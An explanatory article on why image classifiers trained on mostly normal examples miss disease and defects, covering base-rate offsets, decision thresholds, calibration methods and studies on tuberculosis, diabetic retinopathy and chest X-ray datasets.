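# Image classifiers trained mostly on normal examples: why they miss disease and defects, and what helps

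## How a surplus of normal images shifts a classifier's answers

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which calculate their output using adjustable numbers (weights) learned from images that people have labelled. In medicine, farming and manufacturing, the question is often yes or no, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a leaf has a fungus or a circuit board is scratched. An image that shows the disease or defect is a positive, and one that does not is a negative. The share of positives in a set of images is its base rate, or prevalence. Base rates of a few per cent are common because most people who attend a screening programme are healthy and most parts that leave a production line are good. This imbalance between positives and negatives is called class imbalance, and classifiers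 trained on such data tend to label almost everything normal, including many images that show disease or defects.

That behaviour can have several causes, and a fix for one may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Telling the causes apart takes some elementary probability.

### From image to score to decision

A network for a yes-or-no question turns the pixels into a single number z, called the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of −3 gives about 0.05, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, treat this score as the predicted probability that the image is positive, and most software does the same. The program then calls the image positive if the score is above a threshold.

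Scoring an image and deciding how to label it are separate tasks. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's classifiers do both in one step, using a hard-coded threshold of 0.5 that the manual describes as far from ideal for most uses.

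In a set of 1,000 images with a base rate of 5%, 50 are positive and 950 are negative. A program that labels every image normal is 95% accurate but misses every case of disease. Accuracy is still a very common measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, but not at the third, which was on health.

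### The base rate inside the score

Suppose a certain shadow on the lung appears in 40% of patients with a disease and 4% of patients without it. The shadow is ten times as common with the disease as without, so its likelihood ratio is 10. Among 1,000 patients at a 5% base rate, 20 of the 50 diseased patients have the shadow and so do 38 of the 950 healthy ones. The probability that a patient with the shadow has the disease is therefore 20/58, or 0.34. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, 200 diseased patients and 20 healthy ones would have the shadow, and the probability would be 0.91. A classifier that applied a threshold of 0.5 to these probabilities would call a patient with the shadow normal in the first group and diseased in the second.

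Bayes' rule gives the general form, and it is simplest in odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

odds after seeing the image = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it

At a 5% base rate, the odds of disease before considering the evidence are 1 to 19. Evidence that favours disease 10 to 1 raises them to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 19) = 0.34. At a 50% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the same evidence raises them to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11 = 0.91.

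Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of the odds is exactly what an ideal logit would be:

z = log(likelihood ratio) + log(base rate / (1 − base rate))

Only the likelihood ratio depends on the image. The other term, the base-rate offset, is a constant equal to 0 at a base rate of 50% and −2.94 at 5%, so every logit, for sick and healthy alike, is 2.94 lower at 5% than at 50%. An image therefore scores above 0.5 at a 5% base rate only if the evidence favours disease by more than 19 to 1, and at a 1% base rate only if it does so by more than 99 to 1. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) uses the same decomposition for detectors of synthetic images to prove that 0.5 is no longer the best threshold when the class mix and the appearance of the positives change between training and use.

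Networks learn the offset because training adjusts their weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. For each image, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. Its average is lowest only when the outputs equal the true probabilities, which depend on the base rate. A score of 0.34 for the patient with the shadow may therefore be correct, meaning that about 34 of every 100 such patients are ill. If the program then labels all of them "normal", the mistake is in the threshold.

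### Where the threshold belongs

The right threshold follows from what the two kinds of error cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the derivation, which goes back to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the true probability that an image is positive, and let correct answers cost nothing. Calling the image positive risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Calling it negative risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Calling it positive is the cheaper choice when

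p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this gives a threshold of 0.5, so using the software's default means assuming that missing a cancer is no worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048, and the patient at 0.34 is far above it. Among the 58 patients with the shadow, calling them all normal produces 20 misses at 20 units of harm each, or 400 units, while calling them all positive produces 38 false alarms, or 38 units.

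The formula omits the base rate because p already includes it, but the base rate does affect how strong the evidence has to be. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost by the ratio of negatives to positives to get a cut-off for the likelihood ratio. Here that is 1/20 × 19 = 0.95. An image that carries no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is classified as positive by a small margin. This is the better default because recalling all 1,000 patients costs 950 units in false alarms, while recalling nobody costs 1,000 units in misses. With these error costs, a classifier is useful mainly for identifying patients who don't need to be recalled.

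In practice, people rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss may mean death, a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients differ over how the two compare. A popular shortcut is to set the threshold at the base rate. By the formula above, at a 5% base rate this assumes that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not be what anyone believes. Another option is to search for the threshold that does best on held-out images by some chosen measure. Ling and Sheng note that this search needs only a good ranking of the images, not accurate probabilities. They also consider that labelling everything negative is often the right thing to do if the two errors are equally bad and the classifier will meet the same base rate in use as in training.

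### Three failures and how to measure them

A classifier can miss disease because of a problem with its threshold, its calibration or its discrimination. A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the images that score about 0.8 are positive. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positives above negatives, whatever the threshold. A classifier can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, halving every score of a well-calibrated classifier ruins its calibration but keeps the ranking the same. Moving the threshold affects neither calibration nor discrimination because it doesn't change the scores.

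A classifier can miss nearly every case of a disease even when it usually scores diseased images higher than others. For a small project described in *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) briefly trained a network on shrunken chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 others, 4.9% of which were labelled as showing pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). At a threshold of 0.5, the network found 1.2% of the pneumothorax cases. Its accuracy on that label works out at about 95%, the same as for labelling every image free of pneumothorax. Yet a randomly chosen pneumothorax image scored higher than a randomly chosen image without one about 74% of the time, so the network had learned something about collapsed lungs that its decisions barely reflected.

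A program can reach a baseline score on each of the common measures without looking at the images, so a result means little without that baseline for comparison.

| Measure | Definition | Value without looking, at base rate p | At p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 1 − p (label everything normal) | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | Share of positives called positive | 0 (label everything normal) | 0 |
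| Specificity | Share of negatives called negative | 1 (label everything normal) | 1 |
| Precision | Share of images called positive that really are positive | p (call images positive at random) | 0.05 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative | 0.5 (random scores) | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Area under the curve of precision against sensitivity | p (random scores) | 0.05 |
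| Brier score | Mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome (0 or 1); lower is better | p(1 − p) (always predict p) | 0.0475 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over bins of predictions; lower is better | 0 (always predict p) | 0 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Average precision is also called AUPRC, and its mean over several labels is called mAP. The floor for average precision is p, the share of positives in the data, because a random ranking has the same share of positives at the top of the list as everywhere else. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy therefore report average precision as a multiple of this base rate. Their average precision for pneumothorax was 0.138, which sounds low but is 2.8 times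 the floor.

As Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, AUROC stays the same as positives become rarer, provided the scores within each class keep their distribution, while average precision falls. For example, on 1,000 images at a 50% base rate, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 0.89. At a 5% base rate, the same test produces 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, a precision of 0.30. Its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but most of the alarms that someone has to follow up are now false.

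If a classifier always predicts the base rate p, its squared error is (1 − p)² on the positives and p² on the negatives. Weighted by class share, these give a Brier score of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.25 at a 50% base rate but only 0.0475 at 5%, so a published score of 0.045 at the 5% rate looks excellent but barely improves on always predicting the base rate. Mosquera and colleagues propose computing the score separately for positives and negatives and adding the two. This exposes neglect of the positives, but it can also penalize calibrated predictions. At a 5% base rate, always predicting 0.05 is calibrated and gives a sum of 0.905, while always predicting 0.5 gives a better sum of 0.5. In effect, the probabilities that minimize the sum are those that would hold in a population with equal numbers of each class.

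If 5% of images are positive, a program that outputs 0.05 for every image is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, even though it can't distinguish positive images from normal ones. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* warns that a model with a lower Brier score can be the worse calibrated of the two. The Brier score's advantage is that it relates directly to decisions. Flores and colleagues restate a result from the 1960s that it equals the average loss from a classifier's errors over all possible ratios of the harm of a missed positive to the harm of a false alarm, with the threshold set to match each ratio.

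### What the surplus does in training

By itself, the base-rate offset causes only a threshold failure. It shifts all logits equally without changing their ranking, and the probabilities stay correct as long as the base rate is the same as in training. If the base rate changes, the offset is wrong and calibration fails too, a problem discussed in the case of breast cancer screening. Removing the offset is easy in principle. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes a standard method that subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's logit.

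Easy negatives do a different kind of damage, because their combined effect on training can outweigh that of the positives. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied object detectors that check about 100,000 candidate locations in each picture, nearly all of them empty background. They found that easily classified negatives made up most of the loss and dominated the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the next adjustment to the weights. With cross-entropy, the gradient for an image's logit is the image's score minus its label (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). If a network gives every image a score of 0.1, each negative pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.1 and each positive pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.9. With 1,000 negatives per positive, the totals are 100 down and 0.9 up. With 19 negatives per positive,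 as in a medical dataset with 5% positives, the totals are 1.9 down and 0.9 up, so the findings from object detection apply less strongly there.

The pulls balance when every score equals the base rate, since 19 × 0.05 = 1 × 0.95. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that networks learn this constant answer before they learn to tell images apart, and derives the effect exactly for a simple linear network with one class twice as common as the other. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same phase in deep networks. Early in training, the network's accuracy on minority examples dropped to 0%, and it rose later and more slowly than accuracy on the majority. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) attributes the delay to competition between the classes, because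 a step that lowers the total loss can raise the loss on one of them. When training uses small random batches, as it usually does, the direction of the minority's gradient is also noisier.

Discrimination suffers here, at least in a network whose training stops before it has learned the minority class as well as the majority. Calibration can suffer too. *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets* (2020) argues that when one network answers many yes-or-no questions about each image, the many negatives keep pushing scores down after they are already low enough.

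The remaining mechanism is a shortage of positives, which Ling and Sheng distinguish from imbalance as a problem of too little data. A base rate of 5% means 50 positives in a set of 1,000 images and 5,000 in a set of 100,000. The offset is the same in both, but 50 images may not cover the forms that a disease takes. Deleting negatives from the smaller set until the classes are equal would remove the offset, but the network would still have only 50 examples of disease. *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Gao and Huang, 2026) describes the result as a kind of mechanical memory, in which the network memorizes the few positives it has and fails on new ones that look different. This is a failure of discrimination, which adjusting scores or thresholds afterwards cannot fix. The paper calls for at least 50 examples of the rarer class, and for 100 to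 150 where the images are three-dimensional composites from several scanners.

Studies of the shortage of positive examples often fail to separate its effects from those of class imbalance. In *Benchmarking Binary Classifiers Under Class Imbalance Without Rebalancing Techniques*, Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan (2025) cut the minority class in tabular datasets in steps, down to 1% of its original size, while keeping every majority example. Conventional classifiers deteriorated badly. But each cut reduced both the number of positives and their share of the data, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the decline.

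### Why temperature scaling cannot remove an offset

If scores do not match frequencies, they can be corrected on a held-out set of labelled images without retraining the network. Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b), choosing the slope a and intercept b that minimise cross-entropy on the held-out set. Temperature scaling uses σ(z/T), where the temperature T is positive, so it has a slope of 1/T and no intercept. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their benchmarks, and it has become a common default.

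The slope and intercept in Platt scaling correct two different errors, which *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) distinguishes. Overconfident scores are too far from 0.5 on both sides, and a gentler slope brings them closer. The intercept corrects bias towards one class, which makes scores all too high or all too low.

A wrong base rate causes only the second of these errors. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of each class is used where the base rate is 5%. For the patient with the shadow, its logit is 2.30 and its score is 0.91, but the true probability is 0.34. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.94 gives σ(−0.64) = 0.34, and the same two values correct the score of every other image. Temperature scaling, which divides the logit by T, gives 0.76 with T = 2 and 0.56 with T = 10. The score never drops below 0.5, however large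 T becomes, because a positive logit divided by a positive T is still positive.

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After scaling, the average predicted share of each class still differed systematically from its true share. Adding an intercept for each class greatly reduced the gap. With only two classes, this correction is the same as Platt scaling. Vector scaling, one of the calibration methods described in *probly* (2026), also gives each class its own slope.

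Platt scaling needs held-out images with the same base rate of disease or defects as the place where the classifier will be used. With a positive slope, it preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't make the classifier better at separating normal from abnormal images. According to the scikit-learn documentation, it works best when the scores in both classes have the same spread, which is often not the case under heavy imbalance. It also doesn't fix a badly chosen threshold. If the network correctly gives a patient a 0.34 probability of disease, good calibration leaves that number unchanged, and a threshold of 0.5 still labels the image "normal".

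### The families of remedy

- Moving the threshold changes which images the program flags and leaves every score untouched.
- Recalibration, by Platt scaling or a relative of it, brings the scores back into line with observed frequencies.
- Correction for a new base rate adds a constant to every logit when the classifier moves to a different population.
- Resampling changes the class ratio of the training data by repeating positives (oversampling) or dropping negatives (undersampling).
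- Re-weighting makes errors on positives count for more in the training loss.
- Focal loss shrinks the contribution of easy examples, and *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2020) discards the very easiest negatives altogether.
- Augmentation and synthesis add altered copies of the positives or artificial new ones.
- Transfer learning starts from a network that has already trained on other images, so that fewer positives have to suffice for less.
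- Ensembles combine the answers of several networks.
- Anomaly detection learns what normal images look like and flags departures, and can do without positives in training.

Elkan proved that changing the number of negatives can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Making a threshold of 0.5 behave like one of 0.048 means keeping a twentieth of the negatives, which in the running example leaves about 48 of them beside the 50 positives. He still advised training on the data as they come and deciding by cost afterwards, though his argument concerned decision trees and simple Bayesian classifiers, years before deep networks. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a comparison on rocket engine data, also favors moving the threshold. Doing so gave the best fault detection and left calibration unchanged, while the other imbalance remedies detected faults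 about equally well but made the probabilities worse. The comparison was a single run on sensor readings, so it is weak evidence about images.

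## Tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease classifiers trained at controlled ratios

To find out what a surplus of normal images does, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, started with two balanced collections and removed diseased images from the training data in steps. They tested every resulting network on the same images. One collection held chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, half of them showing signs of tuberculosis. The other held retinal (fundus) photographs from the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS), half of them showing diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

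The X-ray training sets had 226 normal films and between 45 and 226 films with tuberculosis. The retinal training sets had 1,000 normal photographs and between 200 and 1,000 diseased ones. At the most skewed setting, diseased images made up 17% of the training images in both collections. The test sets stayed balanced, with 100 X-rays or 300 retinal photographs in each class.

Rajaraman and colleagues tried four networks on the balanced data, all pretrained on everyday photographs, and kept the best for each collection, VGG-16 for the X-rays and DenseNet-121 for the retinal images. Both designs date from the mid-2010s, so their accuracies are of historical interest, but a changed base rate has the same effect on any network. They then adjusted the scores in three ways: Platt scaling; beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve with three parameters; and spline calibration, which fits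 a smooth curve of no fixed shape.

### What calibration and a new threshold recovered

| Training set and decision rule | X-ray accuracy | Tuberculosis found (of 100) | Normal films flagged (of 100) | Retinal accuracy | Retinopathy found (of 300) | Normal retinas flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% positive, threshold 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.742 | 148 | 3 |
| 17% positive, calibrated, threshold 0.5 | 0.605 | 51 | 30 | 0.812 | 220 | 33 |
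| 17% positive, uncalibrated, tuned threshold | 0.635 | 87 | 60 | 0.813 | 226 | 38 |
| Balanced, uncalibrated, threshold 0.5 | 0.785 | 89 | 32 | 0.837 | 252 | 50 |

The counts can be calculated from the accuracies and F-scores that Rajaraman and colleagues published. The team tuned the thresholds to maximize the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. This gave thresholds of 0.163 for the X-rays and 0.214 for the retinal images.

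At the default threshold, the network trained on 45 tuberculosis films called all 200 test films normal. Calibration and threshold tuning both fixed this, with accuracies only three points, or six films, apart, but they produced very different screening tests. Calibration with a threshold of 0.5 found 51 of the 100 cases, while the tuned threshold found 87 and flagged twice as many healthy people. In a population of 1,000 with a 5% base rate, the tuned threshold would find 18 more patients but also raise 285 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't measure the relative harm of these errors. For the retinal images, the two methods gave almost the same decisions.

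Calibration significantly improved decisions at a threshold of 0.5 on the most skewed sets, but made no significant difference on any of them with tuned thresholds. This is expected because recalibrating the scores and then using a threshold of 0.5 amounts to using a different threshold on the original scores.

### How much of the miscalibration was a base-rate offset

Before calibration, the X-ray network's expected calibration error (ECE) at the most skewed setting was 0.324. A program that always output 0.166, the share of tuberculosis in the training set, would have an ECE of 0.5 − 0.166 = 0.334 on a test set where half the films show tuberculosis. The network's miscalibration was therefore about as large as if it had learned little beyond the training base rate. It might still have been well calibrated for patients like those in its training set. Rajaraman and colleagues tested it on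 a population with three times as much disease, and that difference alone is enough to make its scores too low.

The tuned threshold supports the same conclusion. When an ideally calibrated network gives an image a score equal to the training base rate, the image carries no evidence for or against disease. That score is the best threshold on a balanced test set if false positives and false negatives are equally serious. For the X-rays, the base rate was 0.166 and the tuned threshold was 0.163, so knowing the training and test base rates would have been enough to set the threshold without a search. The match was looser in the other sets. For the retinas, the base rate was 0.167 and the tuned threshold was 0.214. In the sets with 60 positives per 100 negatives, where the base rate was about 0.375, the tuned thresholds were 0.358 for the retinas and 0.518 for the X-rays.

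The offset did not cause all of the miscalibration. After balanced training, the X-ray network had an ECE of 0.138 on a balanced test set, where there is no offset. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.046.

At the most skewed setting, the best calibrator reduced the ECE from 0.324 to 0.079 for the X-rays and from 0.212 to 0.033 for the retinal images. The reliability of these figures depends on which images were used to fit the calibrators, which Rajaraman and colleagues do not report. They set aside a tenth of each training set for validation. At the most skewed X-ray setting, that is about 27 films, four or five of them with tuberculosis. A calibrator fitted to those films would have matched its probabilities to a 17% tuberculosis rate and left the offset in place.

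The published numbers practically rule that out. An ECE of 0.079 means that the calibrated scores averaged at least 0.42 on the test set. For a calibrator fitted at a 17% base rate to produce that average, the diseased films would have to average about 0.80 and the healthy ones about 0.04. But 49 of the 100 diseased films scored below 0.5 after calibration, so their average cannot have been above 0.76. The calibrators must have been fitted to roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, and the only such images in the design at that setting are the test images. If the calibrators were fitted to the test images, the calibrated ECEs were measured on the same data used for fitting. The team also used that same ECE to choose which of the three methods to report, and the best method was different at each X-ray setting. The improvement is too large to be an artefact of this selection,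 but 0.079 is probably too low.

The source of the tuned thresholds is less clear. For the calibrated retinal network trained on balanced data, the tuned threshold gave a lower F-score than a threshold of 0.5 (0.834 against 0.837), so the team cannot have chosen it by maximizing the F-score on the test images.

The calibrated scores are right only for a clinic where half the patients have tuberculosis. In a clinic where 5% have it, a score of 0.5 should be 0.05.

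### What no threshold repaired

Average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.649 for the X-ray network trained at the most skewed setting and 0.887 for the one trained on balanced data. Guessing gives 0.5 on a balanced test set, so the skewed network's advantage over guessing was less than half the balanced network's. None of the calibrators changed its average precision, because they kept the films in the same order. As the table shows, the skewed network with its tuned threshold found 87 cases and flagged 60 healthy people, while the balanced network found 89 cases and flagged 32 healthy people.

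The retinal network's average precision was only slightly lower after the most skewed training (0.903) than after balanced training (0.929). Even that gap may be partly chance, because in both collections, networks trained with 60 positives per 100 negatives scored slightly higher than those trained on balanced sets (0.900 against 0.887 for X-rays, 0.946 against 0.929 for retinas). Removing diseased images is unlikely to have helped, so differences of one or two hundredths are more plausibly noise from training a single network per setting and testing it on a few hundred images. The X-ray network's drop of 0.238 is far larger than that.

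Both networks trained at the same ratio, so the ratio alone cannot explain why only one collapsed. The number of positives, 45 for the X-rays and 200 for the retinas, is an obvious possible explanation, but the diseases, the networks and the difficulty of the tasks differed too. Comparisons within each collection cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of positives, because each cut changed both, as in the tabular tests by Nawaz and colleagues.

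Later image experiments have often had the same flaw. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) used a much more extreme ratio on retinal photographs, with one diseased image per 200 normal ones, but again reached it by discarding positives. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) used wildlife and plant photographs with 50%, 5% and 1% in the smaller class. It kept the total number of images constant, so the number of positives still fell along with their share.

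### Separating the ratio from the number of positives

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) did an early study of whether imbalance does harm beyond the loss of data, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*. They removed images from some of the classes in three datasets: handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the test sets balanced and used AUROC averaged over the classes as the main measure.

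Their best evidence that the ratio itself matters comes from oversampling, which adds no new images yet improved AUROC in most of the tests on digits and CIFAR-10. Performance still fell short of a network trained on the full data, so the missing images mattered too. They also compared training sets of equal total size, one in which half the classes were equally rare and one in which class sizes declined gradually, and found that performance dropped much more with the first. The total number of images can't explain that difference. But this is weaker evidence about the ratio, because the rare classes in the first set also had fewer images on average, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having few images.

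Oversampling no longer helped on ImageNet. With 900 classes cut to a hundredth of the size of the others, networks trained without any remedy had an AUROC of about 0.90 and oversampled ones about 0.88. Buda and colleagues thought this difference could be variation between runs. They also found that the imbalance had to be about 100 times as strong on digits as on CIFAR-10 to do the same damage, so the ratio at which imbalance starts to hurt performance depends on the dataset.

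A more direct test is to keep the positives and add negatives. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2021) did this with slices from lung CT scans in *Reducing False-Positives in Lung Nodules Detection Using Balanced Datasets*. The positives were slices showing a nodule, a small growth that can be an early cancer. When trained on 1,086 positives and 1,171 negatives, the network found 98.9% of the nodule slices in the test set. With the same number of positives, it found 78.1% when there were 10,166 negatives and only 32.5% when there were 67,845. When trained on a balanced set with 201 positives, it found 98.3%.

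These results don't prove that the ratio harms the classifier or that the number of positives hardly matters. Liang and colleagues reported neither AUROC nor results at other thresholds. At 62 negatives per positive, the base-rate offset alone would lower sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5, even if the network's ranking of slices were unaffected. The network also flagged only 3 of 20,350 normal test slices, which suggests that a lower threshold could have recovered many nodules with few extra false positives. The result for 201 positives is also hard to interpret because all 201 negatives came from one patient. The test negatives apparently came from that patient too, so the network could have done well by recognizing the patient's chest.

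In *Exploring the Interplay of Dataset Size and Imbalance on CNN Performance*, Davidian, Lahav and colleagues (2024) varied both the class ratio and the size of the training set. They trained a small network from scratch to distinguish chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people and tested it on 500 images of each class. They concluded that balance matters more than size, but their sensitivities suggest a different conclusion when sorted by the number of positive training images.

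| COVID-19 images | Share of training set | Size of training set | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 5,000 | 33.8% |
| 500 | 5% | 10,000 | 42.2% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 82.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 76.6% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 90.8% |

Halving the share of positives while keeping their number the same made little difference to sensitivity, raising it in one case and lowering it in the other. This is surprising because sensitivity was measured at a fixed threshold, where the offset from a lower share should show. Doubling the number of positives from 500 to 1,000 at the same 10% share raised sensitivity from 33.8% to 76.6%. These five results are limited evidence, since each appears to come from a single run, but they suggest that the number of positives matters more than their share.

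Davidian and colleagues also tested whether, given 100 patients, it is better to train with 100 healthy people or with 400. On the balanced test set, the network trained with 100 healthy people had an accuracy of 65.9%, against 61.1% for the one trained with 400. The published accuracies and F-scores imply a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 70% for the first network, and 29% and 94% for the second. The two networks could easily be ranking people equally well and differ only in their thresholds. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.72 for the first network and 0.75 for the second. A lower threshold might therefore undo any harm done by the extra 300 healthy people.

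The effect of extra images on discrimination is easier to see when training compensates for the class ratio. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, did this with photographs of cats and dogs by weighting the loss so that the rarer class counted for more. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and tested on equal numbers of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cats had little or no benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both at the original 5 to 1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs.

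They also proved a result that explains why. Suppose there were unlimited healthy images, so that a classifier knew exactly how common every appearance is among healthy people. Faced with a particular shadow, it would still have to know how common that shadow is among the sick, and only images of sick people can tell it. In the worst case, on a balanced test set, the error above that of the best possible classifier is at least

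1 / (600 × (number of positives)^(1/3))

however many negatives there are. A simple method that discards the surplus negatives attains the same rate, apart from a constant factor. Halving the bound takes eight times as many positives. The proof covers images reduced to a single measurement, with class distributions that vary smoothly, and the bound itself is tiny (0.0005 for 45 positives), so it describes how error shrinks with more data and not how large it will be.

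Even where the shortage of positives is the main constraint, discarding normal images lowers accuracy, because real networks do get some use out of the surplus. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results for CIFAR-10 with half the classes cut to a tenth of their size. Undersampling reached 84.6% accuracy, and the best method reached 87.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, undersampling reached 53.1% and the best method 59.5%.

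## Chest X-ray labels that are almost always negative

The tuberculosis and eye disease experiments set the ratio of sick to healthy images by design. In the large public collections of chest X-rays, the ratio depends on what radiologists wrote in their reports. Each X-ray also has 14 yes-or-no labels for a network to learn, so even an abnormal X-ray is negative for most of them.

### Two collections, label by label

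ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes labelling them by running text-mining software on the radiologists' reports. CheXpert holds 224,316 films of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, also took the labels from reports, but their software could mark a finding "uncertain" where the radiologist had hedged. They counted by study, meaning one examination with one or more films.

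| Label | ChestX-ray14: positive | CheXpert: positive | CheXpert: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 53.9% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 11.9% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) | 10.3% | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.7% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Consolidation (fluid in place of air in the lung) | 4.2% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2.5% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
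| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 2.1% | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.3% |

In ChestX-ray14, 46% of the films show at least one of the 14 findings. But the average abnormal film shows only 1.6 of them, so about 95% of all label values are negative. Removing every normal film would raise the average base rate only from 5.2% to 11.2%, and the rate for hernia, the rarest label, from 0.20% to 0.44%. In CheXpert, fewer than one study in ten is labeled "No Finding", yet 80% of the values for its 12 kinds of abnormality are negative, and 7 of the 12 have base rates below 10%. PadChest, a Spanish collection with 174 labels, is even more imbalanced. *Deep Learning for Understanding Multilabel Imbalanced Chest X-ray Datasets* (Liz, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2022) points out that some of its labels have fewer than 100 films.

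An X-ray labeled "No Finding" may also be abnormal. In ChestX-ray14, the label means that the X-ray shows none of the 14 listed findings, and fractures are not on the list.

The base rates depend on the labelling as well as on the patients. Wang and colleagues first released their collection with eight labels, then updated the text mining and added six more. The share of films labelled with cardiomegaly rose from 0.9% to 2.5%, although the collection had grown by only 3%. Differences between hospitals are larger. An ideal network trained on ChestX-ray14 would score a film above 0.5 for edema only if the film's appearance were more than 48 times as likely with edema as without it. For a network trained on CheXpert, with uncertain studies counted as negative, the threshold would be 2.8 times.

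### Good ranking and no positive calls

Nagarajan and Venkatapathy trained their network on ChestMNIST, a copy of ChestX-ray14 shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its AUROC averaged 0.729 over the 14 labels and was above chance for every one, from 0.643 for nodules to 0.849 for edema. At a threshold of 0.5, the network made no positive calls for 11 of the 14 labels across the 12,000 test images. For the other three, it made the few pneumothorax calls described earlier and detected 14% of effusions and 11% of infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung).

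Cardiomegaly was one of the labels for which the network missed every positive film. About 324 test films (2.7%) had the label, and the network called all of them negative, even though its scores ranked them well above chance. The AUROC was 0.830, and the average precision was 0.184, which is 6.8 times what random ranking would give and the highest ratio of any label.

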